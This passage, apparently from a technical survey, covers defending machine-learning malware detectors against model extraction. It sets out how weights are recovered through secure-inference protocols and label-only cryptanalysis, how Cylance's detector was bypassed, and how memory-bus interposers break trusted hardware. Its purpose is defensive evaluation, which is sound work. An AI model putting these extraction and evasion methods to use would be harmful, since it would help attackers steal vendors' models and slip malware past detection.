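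XRand wasn't designed to prevent copying, and Oksuz and colleagues list its effect on extraction as untested. There is reason to doubt that it would help much, because the attacker still gets exact verdicts and thousands of unaltered SHAP values. Small changes to explanations also had little effect in one attack on image classifiers that Oksuz and colleagues describe, changing the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 points.

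Copying could also undermine XRand's purpose, because anyone who holds a surrogate can calculate SHAP values on it without asking the vendor for explanations. AVHunter did something similar when it located the decisive bytes of new files after learning from yes-or-no answers alone.

### Private counterfactuals

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) studied model copying in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*. Their explainer is a neural network, called the generator, that turns an input into a counterfactual, a similar input that gets a different verdict. They trained the generator with clipping and a noise multiplier of 3. The attacker sent random inputs and trained a surrogate on the counterfactuals it received.

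Ordinary counterfactuals helped the attacker greatly. On a loan-default dataset, the attacker reached 80% agreement with 50 queries, but needed more than 1,000 without counterfactuals. On a credit card fraud dataset, the attacker reached 90% agreement after 100 queries. Private counterfactuals removed most of this advantage. The table shows how agreement rose between 50 and 1,000 queries.

| Dataset | Surrogate trained without counterfactuals | Surrogate trained on private counterfactuals |
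|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 57% to 79% | 60% to 83% |
| Card fraud | 60% to 81% | 63% to 82% |
| California house prices | 59% to 75% | 59% to 68% |

The house-price result doesn't amount to extra protection, because an attacker who found that private counterfactuals made the copy worse could ignore them and train on the plain answers, which gives 75%. Private counterfactuals can therefore bring extraction back down to the level of a service without explanations, but no lower.

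The differential privacy guarantee covers the records used to train the generator, but it does not limit how close a counterfactual can lie to the decision boundary. Agreement fell because the noise made the counterfactuals less informative, and it is unclear whether an analyst could still use them.

Ezzeddine and colleagues measured this in their 2025 experiment by varying the noise in the generator. On the house-price data with an ordinary classifier, the surrogate's highest agreement fell from 80% without noise to 78%, 75% and 72% at noise levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They judged the explanations by how far a counterfactual moved the classifier's confidence toward the opposite prediction. The average shift fell from 0.488 without noise to 0.055 at the highest noise level, where the counterfactuals explained very little. The counterfactuals also became less realistic, with their error score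 rising from 0.113 to 1.116.

Adding noise to both the classifier and the generator lowered the highest agreement to about 70%, but it made the counterfactuals even less realistic. At a classifier noise level of 0.1, the error score reached 3.289. In malware analysis, an unrealistic counterfactual may describe a file that can't exist, such as a program that makes a fractional number of system calls. The vendor could get much the same protection by leaving out the counterfactual, and the analyst would lose little.

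## Answering encrypted queries

Differentially private training protects the files a vendor trained its model on, but not the files customers submit. A hospital or law firm may want an attachment checked without showing it to a security company. Secure inference makes this possible while keeping the model's parameters hidden from the customer. A customer can still copy the model from its answers, and several well-known protocols let a dishonest customer learn far more than the answers.

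### One query, step by step

Suppose that the detector is a neural network. Its linear layers compute weighted sums, and between them ReLU, a simple function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Delphi, a protocol that Pratyush Mishra and others published in 2020, handles the two kinds of layer differently. In outline:

1. The client picks random masks r, one per feature, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The encryption is homomorphic, which means that the server can calculate with numbers it can't read.
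2. The server multiplies the encrypted masks by its weights W, subtracts random numbers s of its own and returns the result. The client decrypts it and now holds Wr − s. The two sides can do all this before there is a file to check.
3. Once the client has a file, it sends the masked features x − r. The server computes W(x − r) + b + s, where b stands for the layer's biases.
4. A garbled circuit adds the two sides' numbers, applies ReLU and masks the result again.
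5. The two sides repeat this for each layer. After the last one, the server sends its number to the client, who adds the two together and reads the answer.

The numbers in steps 2 and 3 are secret shares, which look random separately but add up to the layer's true output:

(Wr − s) + (W(x − r) + b + s) = Wx + b

For example, suppose one neuron has weights 3 and −2 and bias 1, a file has features 5 and 4, and arithmetic is modulo 101. The true output is 15 − 8 + 1 = 8. If the masks are 60 and 17 and the server's random number is 30, the client ends up with 15. The server receives 46 and 88 in place of the features and ends up with 94. The shares add up to 109, which is 8 modulo 101.

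ReLU compares a number with zero, which is awkward to do with sums, so the server prepares a garbled circuit. It writes the calculation as a network of logic gates and gives every wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate it encrypts a small table of output labels, and a client with one label per input wire can open exactly one row. The client gets the labels for its own share through oblivious transfer, a protocol that hides the client's choice of labels from the server. The client can then run the whole circuit without learning the values inside.

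Other designs use homomorphic encryption for the whole network. The client sends encrypted features and gets back an encrypted answer, with no exchange in between. Common schemes support only additions and multiplications, so the vendor has to replace ReLU with a polynomial such as x². The substitution can change the verdict on files near the decision boundary, but it doesn't hinder copying, since the attacker wants to copy the model that gives the answers.

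### What the guarantee allows

Cryptographers define the client's side of the guarantee with an imaginary program called a simulator. The simulator gets the client's inputs x₁ to x_q and the model's answers to them, but not the model. It has to produce a fake record of the conversation that no efficient program can distinguish from the real one:

View(x₁, …, x_q) ≈ Sim(x₁, M(x₁), …, x_q, M(x_q))

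Here M is the model and View is everything the client sees. If such a simulator exists, the encrypted messages don't help an attacker, who could have made equally good ones from the answers alone. The guarantee doesn't limit what the answers reveal, so the threshold search still works just as well.

An encrypted service may even be easier to copy than an ordinary one. In Delphi's last step, the client gets the network's raw output, whereas an antivirus product returns only a verdict. The vendor can fix this by adding one more comparison to the last garbled circuit, so that the client gets only the verdict. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han et al., 2022) also assumes that the client knows the network's architecture, which attackers would otherwise have to guess.

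The inputs are a harder problem. Extracting features from a file under encryption would take a great deal of computation, so the client's software would normally extract them and submit a list of numbers. A dishonest client can then submit any list, including one that no real file could produce, whereas an attacker using an ordinary service has to find a working file for every point they want to test. The vendor could add a check to the protocol that each number is within its permitted range, but proving that the numbers came from a real file would require including feature extraction in the cryptographic protocol.

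### A client that breaks the rules

The guarantee also depends on who follows the protocol. Delphi and many similar protocols assume that both sides are semi-honest, meaning that they follow every step but try to learn what they can from the messages. Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Muse*, argue that this is unrealistic for clients, who are numerous and have varying incentives. They found that a client who cheats can recover the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack on answers alone. (In the slides for their conference talk, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues give the range as 24 to 312.)

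The attack exploits the shares between layers. If a neuron's weighted sum is −3, ReLU turns it into 0 and the client learns nothing about the original value. But the client holds one of the two shares, and can add 100 to it before the garbled circuit runs. The circuit then receives 97, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and afterwards the client subtracts 100 from its new share. The next layer receives −3, as though the ReLU weren't there. The server can't detect this, because its own numbers look random either way.

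A large negative shift instead forces a neuron's output to 0. A client could do this to every neuron before the last layer, then add 1 to its share of a single output. The last layer would receive a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else, and its output would be that neuron's weights plus the biases. If 64 neurons feed the last layer, 65 such queries reveal all its parameters, and the client can move on to the layer before it. Srinivasan and colleagues said in the talk that the number of queries their attack needs grows with the number of parameters and not with the depth of the network. They tested it on networks 100 times deeper than those in the earlier attack, with 60 times as many parameters.

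Muse, the repaired protocol, lets the server detect changes to the client's shares. The server picks a secret number α, and for each value v the two sides hold shares of both v and αv. To avoid detection, a client who shifts its share of v by δ would have to shift its share of αv by αδ, which it can't compute without knowing α. A second mechanism releases the labels for the garbled circuit only if the client's input matches what it received earlier.

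Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that once the client has a file, Muse runs 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than the semi-honest equivalent and sends 1.4 times as much data. Most of the overhead is in the preparation beforehand, which requires about 20 times as much communication as Delphi's, according to the talk's slides. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reduced this overhead with a different garbled circuit. Xu and colleagues report that SIMC needs 28 to 33 times less communication than Muse for functions like ReLU and is at least four times faster overall. Their own SIMC 2.0 is 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC on standard image networks.

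A vendor who offers secure inference to unknown customers needs one of these repaired protocols or an equivalent. The repair only limits a cheating client to what an honest client can do, and an honest client can still extract the model from its answers.

### From answers to parameters

A model's answers to queries can be enough to determine its parameters. The benchmark for Muse was an attack from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020), which treats the network like a cipher and its parameters like a secret key. The attack needs the network's exact numerical output.

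A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, then continues at a different slope. Take a network with one input and one neuron, f(x) = 5·ReLU(2x − 6) + 1. Its output is flat up to x = 3 and rises with slope 10 after that. An attacker who measures the slope at a point on each side of this kink can extend both lines to find where they meet. With several inputs, the slope changes by a different amount in each direction. If the changes are 10, −20 and 5, the neuron's three weights are in the ratio 2 : −4 : 1. The size of the common factor doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it, but its sign does, because it determines on which side of the kink the neuron is active. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can subtract its effects and repeat the process on the second.

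Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries (2^21.5), or about 30 per parameter. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25. If Muse's attack reduced the number of queries by its usual factor on that network, it would need between about 9,500 and 135,000.

The 2020 attack took exponential time to find the signs because it had to try combinations. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023) introduced a polynomial-time method and applied it to a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. Exact extraction may be intractable in the worst case, given the NP-hardness result from the first section, but trained networks are evidently easier to extract than that.

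Until 2024, researchers in this field described label-only access as a defence. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can in principle be extracted from labels alone, but label-only access remained a defence in practice because the attack's computing time grows as n·2^(n² + n + k) for a total of n neurons in k hidden layers. The attack takes about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers, and more than 10^34 for ten neurons.

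Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, found a much faster way to extract a network using the shape of its decision boundary. An attacker who sees only labels can't see the kinks in the output, but can find bends in the boundary, which in a ReLU network is flat except where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search, moves along it to a bend and measures the boundary's direction on both sides. From several bends caused by the same neuron, the attacker can work out its weights. They tested this on an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters.

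That test falls short of a real attack. The group calculated the boundary's direction from the network's internals instead of measuring it with queries, assumed that it had recovered all earlier layers perfectly, and skipped sorting the bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks. A year later, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) pointed out in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and that observing such a neuron switching gets exponentially harder with depth. They proposed recovering its weights from the next layer's bends instead.

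*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, runs the whole label-only attack on trained networks without looking inside them. It gets the signs from bends the attack has already collected. On the side where a neuron is active, the boundary's direction has a component along that neuron's weights, so it varies more in that direction. Fifty bends per neuron gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in a larger test network. The older method needs hundreds of bends per neuron and extra queries.

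| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Exact output | 4,000 parameters | 370,000 | Error at most 2^−40.4 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Exact output | 100,000 parameters | 3 million | Error at most 2^−25 |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label only | 4 hidden layers of 16 neurons, about 13,500 parameters | 5.3 billion | 98.5% and 100% agreement |
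| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label only | 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons, about 14,100 parameters | 106 billion | 99.9% and 99.7% agreement |

The last rows each give two agreement figures, one for networks trained on images of digits and one for networks trained on images of clothing. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise instead of real images, which is normally a weak test. That matters less here because they also compared the weights directly and found the recovered ones accurate to about five decimal places. The attack missed only neurons that are active on at most 1% of the random inputs.

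Nearly all the queries go into collecting bends, at about 265,000 per bend. For each bend, the attacker must find the boundary's direction on both sides, which takes a separate search for each of the 784 inputs. At 0.03 seconds per query, the speed in the antivirus experiments, the smaller attack would take five years and the larger one a century, unless the attacker ran many queries in parallel. Withholding scores therefore makes this kind of attack much harder, raising the number of queries per parameter from about 30 to about 390,000.

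For a malware detector, the threat is smaller still. All these attacks need a fully connected ReLU network of known design, computed at high precision, and a client that can submit any numbers it likes. They do not apply to a detector built from decision trees. Encrypted protocols reveal the design and let the client choose its inputs freely, but they usually round numbers to fit modular arithmetic, which should make tiny changes in slope harder to measure. Someone who only wants to get one file past the detector is still far better off getting verdicts on a few hundred well-chosen inputs than on five billion.

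### Time and traffic

Encryption adds enough computation to slow down both attackers and customers. In 2017, Trinabh Gupta and others used a system called Pretzel to show that an email provider could filter spam in encrypted mail with a protocol of this kind. Recent measurements come mostly from images and genomics, so they indicate the scale of the overhead but not how much a particular security product would incur.

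Answering encrypted queries takes the least computation when the model is simple. One simple model is the support vector machine, an older type of classifier often used to detect spam. *Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that encrypted classification was about 1,000 times slower than ordinary classification, with no significant loss of accuracy. If classifying an email ordinarily takes 50 microseconds, classifying it in encrypted form would take a twentieth of a second, a delay few people would notice.

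Neural networks require much more computation. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) classified encrypted images with ResNet-20, a fairly small image network, in an average of 8.86 seconds per image. They processed the images in a batch of 512, which took about 76 minutes and needed 99 GB of memory. At that rate, a vendor classifying a million files a day would need more than 100 such machines running continuously.

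*CipherGenome*, a system for encrypted analysis of DNA sequences, is among the fastest for its size and gives both time and traffic.

| Version of *CipherGenome* (2026) | Time for 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|
| No encryption | 1.33 s |
| Encrypted, first design | 24.28 s |
| Encrypted, with reusable data published in advance | 6.85 s |
| The same, with compressed weights | 5.03 s |

The best version is only 3.8 times slower than running without encryption. But all the processes ran on the same two graphics processors, so the times don't include the delay of a real network connection. The second encrypted version sends 8.94 MB per token, or about 9 GB for the whole sequence, which would take twelve minutes over an office line of 100 megabits a second. That might be acceptable to a customer checking one suspicious contract, but it is too slow for a mail server.

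Encrypting less of a query can save time. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) describes encrypting only the sensitive region of an image and processing the rest unencrypted, with the same output as full encryption. A mail filter could similarly encrypt a message's text but not its links.

### Defending a model that can't see its queries

Encrypted queries interfere with other defences. Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring and output perturbation among the measures a provider can take, and both normally require a server that can read the queries it answers. In a protocol like Delphi, the server sees neither the file nor the verdict, so it can't tell whether a customer has sent a thousand different contracts or a thousand versions of the same program, each with one byte changed. Yan and colleagues' monitor wouldn't work either, because it compares each query and answer with the training data.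 Leaving part of the input unencrypted would help a monitor only if the attacker didn't change the encrypted part.

The boundary layer could still add its noise, but only inside the protocol. For the malware detector with 2,381 features, the encrypted corner-point test would always have to run all 4,762 extra evaluations, because stopping early would reveal to both sides that the file lies near the boundary. The server can save some work in the first layer, where moving one feature adds a known multiple of that feature's weights, but it still has to run the later layers for every corner. If each evaluation takes one second, a single verdict takes about 79 minutes.

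Linear detectors escape most of this cost. For a detector that flags a file when w·x + b is positive, moving feature i by Δ changes the score by Δ·wᵢ, so some corner changes the label when

|w·x + b| < Δ · max|wᵢ|

The vendor knows the right-hand side of the inequality in advance, and a garbled circuit can check the inequality with one comparison. The server tosses the biased coin and feeds the result into the circuit, which flips the verdict if the file is in the zone and the toss indicates a flip. The client can't see whether the verdict was flipped. To give repeated queries the same answer without storing them, the circuit could derive the coin toss from the hidden features and the server's secret key, with some extra overhead. Adding noise is therefore practical for the simplest spam filters but close to impossible for a large neural network, and in either case customers get the same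 wrong answers as before.

A limit on the number of queries is much easier to enforce, because the server takes part in every evaluation and can count queries without reading them. A limit of 10,000 queries per customer would rule out the label-only parameter attacks, but it would not stop the threshold search, which needs ten queries, or the many evasion attacks that need fewer than 1,000.

A monitor inside the protocol could in principle detect those attacks too. The two sides would keep secret shares of past queries and compute how similar each new query is to them, which takes more computation with every query they keep. The vendor would also have to learn something from the result, even if only that a customer keeps submitting nearly identical files. An honest customer checking successive drafts of a confidential contract would trigger the same alert, and the vendor couldn't look at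 the drafts to rule out an attack.

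## Hiding the model in trusted hardware

Encrypted inference keeps the parameters on the vendor's server. Many endpoint security products, which protect laptops and servers, instead put the whole model on the customer's machine. An attacker who is a customer can then reverse-engineer the program as well as send it files.

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber did this in 2019 with Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they analysed the engine and the model, and found that it relied heavily on text strings and had a strong bias toward one game. Appending a selected list of strings to a malicious file was often enough to get it past the product. They report that this worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to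 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) notes that the rate in Cylance's own tests was 50%, and that the attack would take little effort either way.

An attacker who can only send queries learns about the model's decision boundary one point at a time, and would have found this bias only by happening to test the right strings. Ashkenazy and Zini could read the program, so they saw which features it extracts and how the model weighs them. This let them build a bypass that worked on most malware without a new search for each file.

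Cylance patched the product within three days. It added checks for manipulated features, adjusted the model and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for tampering. It also thought the same method would probably work on other products that use machine learning. Cylance described no change that would stop a customer from reading the next version of the model.

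### How a vendor would use it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to stop other software, even the operating system, from reading a protected region of memory. The processor isolates that region and encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules. Intel's SGX protects part of one program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

The third component, attestation, proves to someone far away what code is running. A vendor could use it to deliver a model to a machine it doesn't trust:

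1. The vendor installs its detector with an encrypted copy of the model, but without the key.
2. When the detector starts, the processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, with a key that the processor's maker vouches for.
4. The vendor checks the report. If the measurement matches its own detector, it sends the key over a connection that ends inside the isolated region.
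5. The detector decrypts the model there and gives the customer only verdicts.

The protection depends on the attestation report, because an attacker who can forge one receives the key on an ordinary machine and can read every parameter. Even a genuine report doesn't show where the machine is, and SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a way to exploit this. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker could divert a connection so that the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

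### What still gets out

The verdicts leave the isolated region by design, so the threshold search and AVHunter would work as before.

Timing and memory-access patterns can leak more than the verdicts do. Encryption hides the contents of memory, but someone who controls the machine may still be able to see which parts of it the detector reads. For example, a decision tree that applies ten yes-or-no tests to each file can have 1,024 endpoints. The verdict reveals at most one bit, while the path through the tree can reveal ten. The vendor can hide the path by having the program run every test in the tree on every file, but that takes 1,023 comparisons instead of ten. An ordinary neural network leaks less this way because it reads all its weights in the same order for every file.

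Such leaks exist on current hardware. AMD's *TDXRay* bulletin describes a tool that traces the memory accesses of TDX virtual machines in very small blocks. AMD considers such side channels outside the threat model of its own SEV-SNP, and advises developers to write code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. AMD responded to a similar tool for SEV-SNP in its *SNPeek* bulletin, which points to two features of its newer Zen 5 processors.

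### Shielding part of a network

The practical obstacle is speed, because TEEs of this kind run on the main processor, while neural networks usually run on a much faster graphics processor. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) found that VGG16, an image network, processed 103 images a second on an unprotected graphics processor and 1.55 inside SGX.

Several research groups therefore proposed to shield only the most sensitive part of a network and leave the rest unprotected. They assumed that an attacker would learn little more from the exposed part than from the model's labels. Zhang and colleagues tested five of these designs against an attacker who starts with a public network of the same type, copies the exposed weights into it, and then trains the result on labels from the target. The attacker's queries were limited to less than 1% of the number of training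 images.

The table gives the accuracy of the surrogates for a network called ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace, a collection of faces.

| Part inside the TEE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 81.63% | 90.78% |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.55% | 70.11% | 85.65% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.94% | 78.01% | 84.65% |
| Largest 1% of weights and ReLU layers (Magnitude) | 89.92% | 74.84% | 64.99% |
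| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 92.61% | 79.28% | 76.43% |
| ReLU layers, with the other weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 91.58% | 78.51% | 89.42% |
| Small private additions to a public network (TEESlice) | 31.40% | 10.90% | 51.95% |
| Whole network | 19.88% | 15.41% | 45.41% |

On CIFAR-10, all five partial designs left the attacker with a surrogate that was at least 87% accurate. ShadowNet's disguise didn't help much, because the attacker could recover 95% of the disguised weights. Shielding more of the network does work. But to bring surrogates down to the level of full shielding, the four adjustable designs needed on average between 82% and 95% of the computation inside the TEE, which saves very little time.

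The designs fail because the vendor trains the network first and splits it afterwards. Training on private data changes all the weights, so no part is safe to leave outside the TEE. TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues' own design, splits the network before training. It leaves a public network's weights unchanged and trains small additional pieces on the private data. Only those pieces and some simple functions, about 5% of the computation, run inside the TEE. The graphics processor runs the public layers on numbers that the TEE has masked. TEESlice processed 6 to 47 times as many images a second as full shielding, and the networks were about as accurate as the originals.

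The last row of the table makes full shielding look stronger than it is. A surrogate with 20% accuracy is useless, but the attacker had sent fewer than 500 queries. With 50,000 queries, Tang and colleagues' label-only attackers reached 88% agreement on CIFAR-10, though on different networks and by a slightly different measure. Even a perfect TEE doesn't stop an attacker from training a surrogate on the model's answers.

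Later work mostly treats full shielding as the best possible result. *TensorShield* (2025) shields only selected blocks of weights and compares its results with the surrogate accuracy when the TEE holds the entire model. MirrorNet puts a lighter version of the network inside the TEE, according to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). Disguising the exposed weights is still risky, and *Amulet* (2025) describes an attack from the GroupCover project that looks for similarities among those weights.

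None of these experiments used a malware detector. TEESlice needs a good public network to build on. Such networks are easy to find for photographs but may not exist for a vendor's own set of file features. TEESlice also has no obvious equivalent for decision trees.

### Attacks on the memory itself

Zhang and colleagues treat the TEE as secure. Three attacks on server processors, made public in October 2025, cast doubt on this assumption when the attacker has physical access to the machine. Each attack requires the attacker to control the server's software and to attach a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module.

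| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; all with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside AMD virtual machines |

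The first two costs come from The Hacker News (2025), and the Xeon generations from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. The WireTap team needed 45 minutes to get its key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign reports for code running with no protection. They also used a report from a different computer to pass the attestation check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors.

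The weakness comes partly from the need to protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that the older SGX on desktop processors could protect up to 512 MB. To reach a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some earlier safeguards and adopted deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

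Neither Intel nor AMD regards this as a flaw to repair. Intel says its memory encryption isn't designed to protect against attacks with physical interposers, and it didn't plan to issue CVE entries for WireTap and Battering RAM. An optional integrity mode on its newer Xeons adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption on current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail, because AMD's protection isn't designed to stop physical attacks either.

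By September 2026, the equipment for attacking DDR5 servers was much cheaper than TEE.fail's. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used $159 worth of parts to interfere with SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. On TDX, the attack forged the measurement in an attestation report, and Intel's stronger integrity mode doesn't prevent this. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models and that no simple software patch is possible.

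AMD fixes flaws that an attacker can exploit with software alone. It released firmware updates for Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026 that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Five months later, *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack that used the same part of the processor to achieve the same results. AMD has also mitigated at least one physical flaw that it considered out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* bulletin.

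For a cloud customer, the makers' position is defensible, because a reputable data centre has guards and locked racks. Some services now check that a machine is in such a place before they trust its reports. An endpoint security vendor can't do that, because its product has to run on customers' own machines, and the attacker may be a customer. The attacker needs only one forged report to get the model's key, and can then share the parameters with anyone.

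The attacks in the table don't directly apply to laptops and phones, which use different protection. But Chuang and colleagues also describe a general shift of TEEs from desktop hardware to servers, so many of the machines a vendor has to protect may have no suitable TEE.

### On the device or in the cloud

Shielding the model still has some value, because it would have forced Ashkenazy and Zini either to attack the hardware or to search for the bias with queries. But it does not prevent an attacker from training a surrogate on the model's verdicts.

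Trusted hardware could in principle also limit queries by counting them inside the isolated region, where the machine's owner can't simply edit the total. But the count has to survive a restart, and the owner could restore an older copy unless the hardware can detect that the copy is out of date. The limit would also have to be high, because a full scan of a disk with 300,000 files uses as many queries as 4,500 of AVHunter's searches.

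A vendor can avoid most of these problems by keeping the detector on its own servers. Customers then never hold the parameters, even in encrypted form, and the vendor can log every query.

Checking files over the network causes delays. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, an installer that opens 2,000 new files one after another takes 100 seconds longer. Uploading the files adds more time, about four seconds for a 10 MB file at 20 megabits a second. The customer's machine could extract the features and send only those, which would be less than 10 kB for 2,381 numbers. But an attacker would then have the feature extractor on their own machine, and Skylight's bypass of Cylance's product used an analysis of how the product extracted its features. The customer also has to let the vendor see the files, or at least their features, and Zhang and colleagues give privacy and speed as the main reasons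 for running models on the device.

A cloud detector also stops working when the connection drops. The product must then block unknown files, let them run, or fall back on a local model. Most customers wouldn't tolerate the blocking, and letting unknown files run lets malware through. With a local fallback, the vendor can keep its best detector secret, but an attacker can reverse-engineer the fallback at leisure and target offline machines.

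## Keeping a protected detector up to date

The defences described so far protect one version of a detector. Vendors have to replace versions often, because malware changes and an unchanged detector misses more and more of it. If a privacy tool makes each replacement slower or more expensive, tests on a fixed model won't show it.

### How quickly detectors age

*TESSERACT* (2018) retested Android malware detectors that had looked excellent in earlier studies. It used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged files that really are malicious) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. One detector scored 0.91 when its training and test apps were drawn at random from the same three years, but 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. A second detector's score fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The random split had allowed both detectors to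 be trained on malware newer than some of the test files.

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) followed the decline for longer, using over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. A detector trained on the first two years missed 1.7% of malware from those years, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 onward. Results varied widely from year to year, so these averages are only a rough guide.

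No vendor goes ten years without updating a detector, so the decline within a single year is more relevant. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a decision-tree detector on Windows files first seen by September 2019 and tested it on each of the next twelve months. Its F1 dropped from 0.975 to 0.91. The table shows selected months, and its last column is calculated from the other three.

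| Month | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | Share of malware from new families | Missed, all malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.6% | 50.3% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| January 2020 | 3.8% | 34.4% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| April 2020 | 2.9% | 10.2% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| June 2020 | 4.8% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| July 2020 | 11.1% | 7.5% | 23.2% | 10.3% |
| September 2020 | 15.3% | 27.0% | 15.1% | 17.1% |

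The detector stayed accurate for nine months and then got worse quickly. In the last month, about three quarters of the malware it missed came from families it had trained on that had since changed. This is fairly good news for a vendor who trains with differential privacy, because a large, well-known family supplies plenty of new examples, and private training works least well on rare ones.

Other recent measurements show slower declines. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the score of a detector using a standard set of file features fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and they conclude that its features withstand several weeks of drift. The detector did worse on malware families absent from the training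 data.

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) found no significant trend in the performance of any of five frozen detectors over nine months. The malware was older than the models behind some of those detectors, which may have helped them. On a different malware collection, the paper's detectors still ranked files well, but the old thresholds let about half of the malware through. Setting a new threshold takes much less work than retraining because only one number changes.

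Network detectors drift too. Some malware contacts its operators through algorithmically generated domain names, and *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors miss far more of these names as the gap between training and test year widens.

Retraining recovers much of the loss. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026), a Windows detector that was never updated caught 56.6% of the malware on average at a false positive rate of 1%, while one retrained every month on all the labelled data caught 86.7%. The Windows data combined two datasets with different sampling methods, which probably widened the gap. For Android, the figures were 71.9% without updates and 83.1% with monthly retraining. But *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier work, warns that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

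### What each retraining costs in privacy

Suppose a vendor uses differential privacy to train on customers' confidential files and publishes a new detector every week. Anyone who keeps the old versions can compare them, so a file used to train many versions is more exposed than a file used to train one. The vendor therefore has to account for the total privacy loss across all the versions.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke introduced in 2016, is a convenient way to do this. Each training run has a cost ρ, which depends on the noise, and the costs of successive runs add up. The total converts to the usual budget by

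ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With ρ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, and one run gives ε = 0.01 + 0.74 = 0.75. A file's total privacy loss after a year depends on how many runs included it.

| What each run trains on | Runs that include one file | Total ε for that file |
|---|---|---|
| New files only | 1 | 0.75 |
| The last four weeks, every week | 4 | 1.5 |
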